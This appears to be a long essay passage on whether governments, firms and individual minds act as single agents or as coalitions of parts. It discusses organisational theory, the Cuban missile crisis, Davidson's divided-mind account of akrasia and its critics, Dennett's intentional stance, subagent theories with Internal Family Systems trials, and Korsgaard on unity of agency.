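Allison took much of Model II from research on businesses. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March describe a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. These people settle on targets for things like output, stock, sales and market share, rather than sharing a single goal such as profit. For each of these, they aim to reach a set level rather than the highest possible one.

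A firm's targets may be incompatible, but the firm seldom notices because it deals with them one after another. Cyert and March call this the "quasi-resolution" of conflict. For example, a furniture maker might want to keep the cost of each chair to £40 or less and deliver 95 percent of orders on time.

| Production schedule | Cost per chair | Orders on time |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of one design | £36 | 85% |
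| Short runs of many designs | £44 | 98% |
| A mixture | £40 | 95% |

The firm starts with long runs. Customers complain about late deliveries, so it changes to short runs. Then the accountants complain about costs, and it changes back. If it alternates every quarter, chairs cost £40 on average, but only 91.5 percent of orders arrive on time. The mixture would meet both targets, but nobody looks for it, because each search begins with the latest complaint and ends when that complaint stops.

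An outsider would think the managers couldn't make up their minds, and would be partly right. The firm behaves like the robot that walked back and forth between food and water. But taking turns also lets the firm avoid an argument. To choose a permanent schedule, it would have to decide how many late deliveries to accept in order to make a chair for a pound less, and the sales department and the accountants might never agree.

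When business is good, a firm can afford extra stock and staff, which are part of what Cyert and March call organisational slack. This slack lets the firm meet its departments' conflicting targets at once. If orders fall and the slack disappears, the departments start to quarrel. Everyone's goals are the same as before, but an outsider could easily blame a new manager.

Much of what firms do involves no conflict. Cyert and March studied how one department store set its prices. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 came to $20 and sold for $19.95. A computer program that followed the store's rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny. An economist who saw only the prices might look for a strategy behind the 95-cent endings, when the buyer was just following a rounding rule.

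### What did Congress intend?

American judges who have to interpret an unclear law often ask what Congress intended. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that this can be a mistake, because Congress is a "they", not an "it". Each member has intentions, but majority preferences can run in a circle, as they did with Mira's flats. When they do, the law that passes depends on who sets the order of the votes, so the same members with the same wishes could have passed a different one.

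In 1956 the House of Representatives debated a bill to help pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. A person who improved a proposal and then rejected it would seem confused or devious.

The House contained at least three groups. Many northern Democrats wanted the money and the amendment. Southern Democrats were much more willing to accept the money without the amendment. Many Republicans didn't want to spend the money at all, and some of them voted for the amendment and then against the bill. If we ask whether "the House" opposed segregation or opposed school spending, neither answer fits both votes. (Political scientists still disagree about whether the original bill would have passed, so this may not be a true voting cycle.)

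Even if Shepsle is right, a legislature can sometimes have an intention. Its members may all vote for a road safety law because they want fewer deaths. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast replied in 1994 that even a divisive law has a coalition behind it, and that judges can look at how the law's effects were described to the members whose votes it needed. That seems right to me, but judges would still have to weigh several people's intentions, which was Shepsle's point.

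### Plots and blunders

Governments make the same mistake about each other. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis concluded from many historical cases that governments tend to see other states as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. They look for a plan behind accidents, slips and things officials did on their own initiative. One likely reason is that officials hear their own colleagues argue every day but see only what a foreign government finally does. We can't judge from Jervis's cases how common the mistake is, since historians mostly write about the misunderstandings that mattered.

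Outsiders who treat a government as a single agent can mistake internal division for cunning. In May 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party, flew alone to Scotland to offer Britain peace. Most historians think he hadn't told Hitler, who was furious. But Stalin didn't believe a man of Hess's rank could have conducted his own foreign policy. He suspected that Britain and Germany were making a deal against him, and he was still questioning Churchill about it in 1944.

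The same assumption can make a divided government look stupid. Between 5 September and 14 October 1962, no American U-2 flew over western Cuba, where the Americans would find the first missile sites they discovered. Allison attributes the gap to how officials reacted after a U-2 was shot down over China on 9 September, whereas critics later accused the intelligence agencies of clinging to their preconceptions. The State Department worried about the diplomatic damage from losing another plane, and intelligence officials worried that an outcry would end the flights altogether. They agreed to avoid the west of the island, where anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready. When they decided in October to fly there after all, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should go.

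Cloud also delayed the flight, so the argument between the CIA and the Air Force probably caused less of the delay than Allison thought. But the gap in September did come from a compromise between people who were each protecting something important, and it left the United States unable to watch the place it most needed to see.

### Seeing quarrels that aren't there

Outsiders can also overestimate the conflict inside a government. In 1972 the political scientist Stephen Krasner objected that Allison had underestimated the power of the president, who chooses the heads of the main departments and mostly chooses people who share his values. Krasner also thought Allison's approach was bad for democracy, because leaders could blame the bureaucracy for their own decisions.

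Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. He may have to if they have powerful friends in Congress or know things he doesn't. But they find little sign of bargaining in the committee that advised Kennedy on the Cuban missiles, and the blockade seems to have been what he wanted. They cite Wilfrid Kohl's finding that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides weren't paying attention or didn't know what they wanted. That may be true in general, but Khrushchev was paying close attention to Cuba and still wasn't told that its palm trees wouldn't hide the missiles.

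Officials can argue heatedly even when they share the same goals. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the missile sites, but they may all have wanted the missiles gone without a war and differed only about how to achieve it. Bendor and Hammond suggest that people who disagree about facts will usually try to persuade each other, and bargain only as a last resort. So a dispute is probably about beliefs if the minutes of the meeting are full of evidence and predictions, and more likely to be about goals if they are full of concessions.

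Erratic behaviour isn't good evidence of internal conflict, because a very simple rule can produce it. Suppose a ministry spends a fraction x of its maximum budget this year and 3.7 × x × (1 − x) next year. If x starts at 0.4, it goes to 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91. An outsider might think rival factions were taking turns in office. Duplicated work can also look like rivalry or waste, even when it raises the chance of success. The US Navy had several teams independently develop a key part of the Polaris missile. If three independent teams each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent.

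A single rational actor may even have a reason to be unpredictable. Bendor and Hammond describe a game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles in Cuba and the United States decides how closely to look. The Americans get 1 if they look closely and there are missiles, −1 if they look closely for nothing, −1 if they miss missiles that are there, and 2 if they relax and there are none. If the Soviet Union sends missiles with probability q, the two American options are worth:

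- Looking closely: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- Relaxing: −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q

These are equal when q is 0.6. At any other value the Americans would have a clear best choice, and the Soviet Union could exploit that by changing its plan. So in equilibrium it sends missiles 60 percent of the time, and the Americans also have to choose at random. Someone who watched the game many times would see a government do different things in identical circumstances, although it had one goal throughout.

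Bendor and Hammond's most serious complaint is that Model III has so many ingredients, including officials' personalities, that it is hard to say what it rules out. They also find it unclear where Model II stops and Model III begins, because Allison puts conflicting goals into both. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book still has some of these problems.

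Kennedy's advisers misread Moscow in two opposite ways on the same day of the Cuban missile crisis. On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday he publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of the advisers guessed that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled him, but he had added the demand himself, after deciding that an invasion was less likely than he had feared. That afternoon the advisers learned that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba, and took it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. In fact, Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order to fire without asking Moscow.

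## Are the parts real, or only a way of describing behaviour?

When we say that part of a woman wanted to get up and part of her didn't, we may be naming two things inside her, or we may only be describing what she did. Nobody can question her wish to stay in bed separately from her. The Soviet generals who ordered the attack on the U-2, by contrast, existed separately from the government they served. They had their own headquarters, and an investigator could have questioned them without Khrushchev in the room.

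### Davidson's argument for a divided mind

In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), Donald Davidson argued in four steps that the mind has real divisions.

1. We explain an action by citing the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that caused the action and made it look sensible to the agent.
2. In akrasia, a desire causes something without being a reason for it.
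3. We understand how this happens between two people, because one person's desire can cause another person's action without being the other's reason.
4. So to explain akrasia, we have to suppose that a single mind is partly divided.

Davidson's main example comes from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and puts it where he found it. This is odd but not irrational, since he had a reason for everything he did. In Davidson's altered version, the man decides that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and he goes back anyway.

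He still has a reason for going back, since someone might get hurt. But he also believes he ought to do whatever he judges best overall, and he ignores that principle. According to Davidson, the man's desire to move the branch affects him twice. First he weighs it against the time and trouble, and it loses. Then it makes him ignore the result. The desire gives him a motive for ignoring his principle, but it doesn't count against the principle. Similarly, a young man may want shapely calves so much that he comes to believe he has them. His wish causes the belief without giving him grounds for it.

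This kind of cause is hard to classify. The man wasn't irrational if the desire was a blind force, like a gust of wind, because then something merely happened to him, and he wasn't irrational if it was a good reason either. Davidson's solution starts with how one person can affect another. A gardener grows a beautiful flower because she wants her neighbour to come into her garden, and he comes in to look at it. Her desire caused his visit but wasn't his reason for visiting, and neither of them did anything puzzling. If one mind held two partly separate sets of beliefs and desires, one set could likewise cause something in the other without being a reason for it.

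Davidson's claim about these parts is modest. Each is more consistent than the mind as a whole, and the boundary between them falls where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The parts can overlap, and he doesn't say how many there are or how long they last. He also denies that each one must contain a little agent.

### Akrasia without parts

The first step holds up fairly well against criticism. Philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Antony Flew had accused Freud of confusing reasons with causes. Davidson replied that a desire can be both, since the man in the park wouldn't have gone back if his wish to remove the danger hadn't moved him. People sometimes act for no further purpose, as when someone kicks a door in anger, but this man had one.

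The last step is much weaker. Davidson mentions someone who hums a tune to remember a name. The humming causes the memory but isn't a reason for it, and nobody needs a divided mind to do this. The same is true of a man who dislikes his own envy and gets rid of it. His disapproval comes from other values, and the envy itself gives him no reason to drop it. Davidson accepts both cases. So a mental cause that isn't a reason doesn't always produce irrationality, and the question is why akrasia should need a divided mind when humming doesn't.

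Edmund Henden (2004), in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, argues that it doesn't need one. The gardener's desire works indirectly, through the flower, and that may be enough to explain why it isn't her neighbour's reason. The man's desire to move the branch could also work indirectly, by making him ignore his principle, even if the desire and the principle belong to the same undivided mind. Henden also thinks the puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A reason can justify an action or merely motivate it. The man's worry about the branch was a reason that motivated him to go back but didn't justify going, because by his own reckoning he had better reasons to stay on the tram.

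The philosopher Alfred Mele had already explained akrasia without parts in his 1987 book *Irrationality*. He argued that the strength of a desire may not match how highly the agent rates it. Suppose the man rates getting home at 6 and moving the branch at 4, but his desires for them have strengths of 5 and 7. He will judge that he should stay on the tram, but he will get off. On Mele's view, he may have been able to resist, for instance by thinking about his dinner instead of the branch, but failed to try.

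John Heil makes the same point about a teacher who insults a student against his better judgement. In a passage quoted in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which defends Davidson, Heil suggests that the desire to insult the student simply has "motivational clout disproportionate to my assessment of it."

This leaves open why strength and rating should come apart. Henden offers three explanations, and thinks different cases may need different ones.

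- One feature of an option may catch the agent's attention. Someone who has decided not to have another glass of wine thinks about how calming it would be, and wants it more without rating it any higher.
- A reward may be close. Someone who planned an early night finds at eleven o'clock that staying up has become more attractive.
- Giving in may relieve the discomfort of the struggle. A smoker who is trying to quit accepts a cigarette partly to stop feeling torn, and tells herself it will be the last, though she can see how hollow that sounds.

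Henden is cautious about the second explanation, because someone who decides at eleven that staying up is better has changed her mind, so she isn't acting against her judgement. The same doubt applies to many of the preference reversals economists have studied.

Mele and Henden show that akrasia doesn't prove that a mind has parts, though they don't rule parts out. If one process rates options and another drives behaviour, and the two can disagree, then the mind is divided in some way. But neither process needs goals of its own, so this division isn't enough to make a person a coalition.

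### Whose irrationality is it?

If Ann believes that a shop is open and Ben believes that it is closed, one of them is wrong, but neither is irrational. Similarly, if we assign a person's conflicting beliefs to separate parts of her, we may explain how she can hold both but lose the irrationality we set out to explain. Szanto (2017) raises this objection in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, arguing that the tension in akrasia has to exist within a single agent, who needs a unified point of view from which to judge what she ought to do.

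Davidson has a partial answer. The man in the park weighed the branch against his time and trouble, so both considerations must have been in the same part of his mind. Because the parts overlap, his judgement and his desire to go back can both belong to him, unlike Ann's and Ben's beliefs, which belong to two different people. But the argument relied on the parts resembling the gardener and her neighbour, and the more the parts overlap, the weaker that resemblance becomes.

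Dividing the mind also conflicts with another of Davidson's views. He thought nobody can have a belief in isolation. We can't say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless she also has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. To understand people at all, we have to start by assuming they are mostly consistent and mostly right. In a Japanese article, Masako Ota (2005) concludes that dividing the mind seems inconsistent with this holism, and that we can explain irrational beliefs more simply by the motives behind them. Davidson admitted the conflict but thought it a matter of degree, since we can make sense of a small inconsistency in someone who is otherwise reasonable. He also warned that if we explain irrationality too well, "we turn it into a concealed form of rationality".

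The philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts something close to that result. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), he argues that people whose beliefs and desires vary from one context to another can reasonably attribute some of them to "part of me" and others to "me". A person can then judge one thing best from the standpoint of the part and another from the standpoint of the whole. If she acts on the first judgement, she is akratic, but Sebo thinks she isn't necessarily irrational or to blame.

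### Little people in the head

Philosophers who divide the mind don't all mean the same thing by a part. Henden compares three versions and objects to each.

| Who proposed it | What a part is | How long it lasts | Henden's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Davidson | A set of beliefs and desires that causes something it doesn't justify | Perhaps only until the action is over | It gives akrasia another name without explaining it |
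| Sebastian Gardner | A cluster of beliefs and desires around a long-term goal | As long as the goal | All behaviour comes from some cluster, so clusters don't explain why the wrong one won |
| David Pears | A centre of agency that can plan and manipulate | Longer than the action | The part would have to act before it existed |

A guest at a party accepts another drink after deciding not to. Gardner would say that her desire for the drink joined a cluster of beliefs and desires about enjoying herself, and gained strength from it. But her decision not to drink also belonged to a cluster, one concerned with getting things done, and the theory doesn't explain why that cluster was weaker. Pears would say that a part of her wanted the drink and stopped her belief that she was being foolish from having its usual effect. This explains why she accepted, but Pears also defines the part by that belief's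 failure to have this effect, so the part seems to come into existence only through something it has already done.

Pears's version also faces the homunculus objection, that it explains what a person does by putting a little person (a homunculus) in her head. To hold back the guest's belief, the part must know what she believes, foresee the belief's effects and choose how to stop it. If we need parts to explain how she can plan, deceive and give in to temptation, and the parts can do all of that too, we will need smaller parts to explain them.

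Jean-Paul Sartre used an argument of this kind against Freud. A patient in analysis often resists as the analyst gets close to the truth, perhaps by changing the subject or missing appointments. According to lecture slides from UC Davis, Sartre considered which part of the patient is resisting. He ruled out the ego, which can only guess at the hidden wish, as the analyst does, and the id, which is trying to express the wish. That leaves the censor, the mechanism that keeps the wish out of awareness. But the censor has to know what the wish is and recognise it as something to hide. Sartre concluded that the censor is aware of the wish in order not to be aware of it, so it deceives itself just as the patient was supposed to.

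Sartre's conclusion that the censor deceives itself doesn't follow as easily as he thought. A censor that knows about the wish and hides it from the ego is deceiving the ego, as a government censor deceives newspaper readers. It would be deceiving itself only if every part of a mind knew what any one part knows, which Freud denied. The homunculus objection is limited in a similar way. A theory of akrasia can include little agents as long as none of them is akratic, and Davidson's parts are more consistent than the person they belong to.

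The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general reply in the 1970s. He argued that a theory can posit little people in the head as long as each is less capable than the person and the smallest are so simple that a machine could replace them. In evolutionary psychology, according to Ilie and Jaeggi, a module takes in certain cues, applies a rule to them and produces an output. A censor could work like that. It might turn attention away from any thought that had led to distress before, without understanding the thought, just as a spam filter blocks an email without understanding it. Ilie and Jaeggi also warn against expecting one component for each function. The body fights infection with many overlapping mechanisms, and a mind might also use several to keep a wish out of awareness.

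But simplifying the parts removes the abilities that made the conflicts Schelling and Ainslie described look like contests between people. A mechanism that only redirects attention can't bargain, make promises or look for loopholes. The philosopher Zina Ward, in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, writes that a theory based on dividing the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on."

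### One person with conflicting interests

In *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, Gordon Foxall, who studies consumer behaviour, describes vowing at breakfast not to watch television that evening, then watching it anyway. Some economists would give the morning and evening selves separate utility functions. Foxall replies that there is one person throughout, and only his situation has changed. At breakfast the programmes are hours away, but in the evening he can watch them immediately.

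Foxall gives two reasons. One is that a person can do only one thing at a time and so has only one utility function at a time. This seems to prove too much. A parliament passes one version of a law at a time, but that doesn't show that its members all want the same thing. Foxall treats a utility function as a summary of what someone does, so it can't reflect any conflict that comes before the action.

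His better reason is that if the morning self and the evening self were different people, the evening self would have no more cause to regret breaking the vow than to regret a stranger's broken vow. The conflict exists only because the same person made the vow and broke it. This is a good argument against dividing a person completely, but someone could be continuous in this way and still have parts, as a married couple does.

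Foxall allows for competing systems in the brain, one impulsive and one more controlled, but insists that beliefs and desires belong to the whole person and never to these systems. He locates the person in a third system, the Reflective Mind, which resolves conflicts between the other two and must be separate from them, as a judge must be from the lawyers on both sides. But this third system imagines the future, compares the options and then decides. That is much of what we wanted to explain about the person, so his theory may have a homunculus of its own.

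### When does it help to call something an agent?

Dennett had a different test for whether something has beliefs and desires. To predict a chess program's next move, we could trace the electric currents in the computer or study the program's code. It is usually far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if this stance reliably predicts what something does, that thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

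So we should treat a part as an agent if doing so lets us predict behaviour better. Kay's veto committee fails this test because we could already predict the same behaviour from the gap in her preferences.

Suppose the woman with the alarm clock puts it in a drawer. If turning it off is only a reflex, her hand will go to where the clock used to be, and she'll have to get up. If something in her is pursuing sleep, she'll open the drawer, and next week she may take out the battery or buy earplugs. An observer can predict all three actions by assuming that she is pursuing sleep, but would need a separate reflex to explain each one. So we should credit her with a goal at six in the morning. But a single agent who prefers sleep at six would behave the same way, so this doesn't show that she has two parts.

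For that, we would want signs of the second goal while the first controls her behaviour. Davidson mentions someone who "forgets" that it is Thursday because he doesn't want to keep an unpleasant appointment. If the woman sincerely intends to get up, but forgets to set the alarm more often before days she dreads than before days she looks forward to, then something may be working against her plan even at eleven at night. Dread might also just make her tired and forgetful, but then she should forget to lock the front door more often before those days too.

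A part can pass Dennett's test without being something a surgeon or a brain scanner could find. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can cut a centre of gravity out of a chair, but we can use it to predict when the chair will fall over. He also accepted that two descriptions might predict someone's behaviour about equally well while attributing different beliefs to her, with nothing to settle which is right. Foxall wouldn't accept this, because he considers it an error to attribute beliefs to anything less than a person.

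### Protectors and exiles

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, by Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, explains everyday behaviour in terms of many parts within a person. His theory draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. Its therapists describe the mind as having "exiles", which carry painful memories, and "protectors", which try to keep those memories out of awareness or prevent similar events.

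Sotala gives the example of Eric, who would seem to an observer to keep making promises he can't keep. Eric learned as a child that it was dangerous to disagree with people, so one protector makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

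Sotala connects this to a theory of how the brain selects actions, in which different systems send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and a strong bid suppresses the others. For example, someone eating in a restaurant stays in her chair because the bid to eat is strongest, until a dangerous animal comes through the window and the bid to run away becomes stronger. On Sotala's account, protectors' bids carry extra weight, so they can override a plan that the rest of the mind thinks sensible. He concludes that akrasia is "subagent disagreement about what to do."

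The parts needn't control one another directly. Sotala quotes a passage in which Minsky, bored and sleepy, kept himself working by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem, though the rival had never cared about it. Minsky explained that the part of him that wanted to work used anger to hold off sleep. It had to use a fantasy because a mind in which any part could switch off hunger or tiredness directly wouldn't survive for long.

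Some of these parts do better than others on Dennett's test. Sotala counts an old habit, such as checking a phone when bored, as a subagent. But a habit may have no goal, and psychologists can check this by making the reward worthless. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many times often keep pressing it after they lose their appetite for the food. If we treated the habit as an agent that wants food, we would wrongly predict that they would stop.

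Eric's third protector is harder to judge. If his exhaustion serves to excuse him from promises, it should be worse before requests he would hate to refuse than before equally tiring work he chose for himself. If he is just overworked, he should be equally exhausted before both. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* reports no test like this. The theory is also very flexible, because whenever someone fails to change, we can suppose that a protector nobody has noticed is objecting. Sotala says we sometimes can't drop a bad habit because the mind as a whole isn't convinced that dropping it would be better. That may be true, but it is close to what Davidson warned about, because it turns Eric's apparent failure into a sensible response to a danger his protectors overestimate.

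Trials of Internal Family Systems therapy have had some encouraging results. In 2013 Nancy Shadick and colleagues reported on 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis, about half of whom had nine months of the therapy while the rest received education about their illness. The therapy group had less pain and better physical function afterwards. A year later they were still less depressed and kinder to themselves, but there was no lasting improvement in anxiety or in the disease itself. In a small 2017 study of depressed female students, Shelley Haddock and colleagues found that it and more established therapies both reduced symptoms, with no significant difference between them. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues gave sixteen sessions to 17 adults who had been traumatised in childhood. A month later, 92 percent of those assessed no longer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, but there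 was no comparison group, so some might have recovered anyway.

Even much larger trials with better results wouldn't show that protectors and exiles exist. A grieving son may feel better after writing a letter to his dead father, but that isn't evidence that his father read it. Talking to a "protector" might help because it makes people less harsh with themselves, or because it lets them think about painful memories at a safe distance. Haddock's result fits either explanation, since students did about as well in therapies that don't use the idea of protectors. A client asked to find a protector will probably find one, so the therapy may also create some of the parts it describes.

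A better test would have clients and therapists write down what each protector wants and predict what it will do in future situations. Other clinicians could predict the same clients' behaviour from an ordinary list of their symptoms and habits. If the predictions based on protectors were more accurate, we would have a reason to take the protectors seriously, whether or not the therapy worked.

### Does acting require unity?

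In a 1989 essay, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that a person is one agent because she has one body and has to decide what to do with it. Even if the two halves of her brain wanted different things, they would have to reach some agreement before she could go anywhere. She also can't deliberate without treating the decision as hers, and this makes her one agent even if no single thing inside her does the deciding.

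Korsgaard developed the idea in *Self-Constitution* (2009). If a muscle spasm jerks someone's arm, the arm moves but the person hasn't done anything. A movement counts as the person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole. If appetite and reason simply fight and the stronger one moves the body, the movement comes from the winner, and it is unclear why we should call it the person's. Korsgaard prefers a model she finds in Plato, in which the soul is like a city with a constitution. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to adopt it, and what follows is the act of the whole city, including the citizens who would have voted the other way.

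Her argument allows a person to have parts, as long as the parts do more than fight. A constitution is an aggregation rule, and a city needs one because its citizens disagree. A person could likewise have several parts with different goals and still act as one agent, if the parts had a settled way of deciding. By the same standard, the order to fire on the U-2 was the generals' act more than the Soviet government's, because it bypassed the government's procedure for making such decisions.

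Akrasia is the difficult case for Korsgaard. The man who got off the tram went against his own decision, so the procedure failed, but no one else was directing him. He walked back to the park deliberately, and we would blame him if he had knocked someone over on the way. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees and that a defective action is still an action. Davidson would agree that the man acted. He rejected the idea that passion simply overpowers people, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children, because someone who is overpowered doesn't act intentionally. But if a person who is only partly unified can act, then the fact that someone acted doesn't show that she has no parts in conflict.
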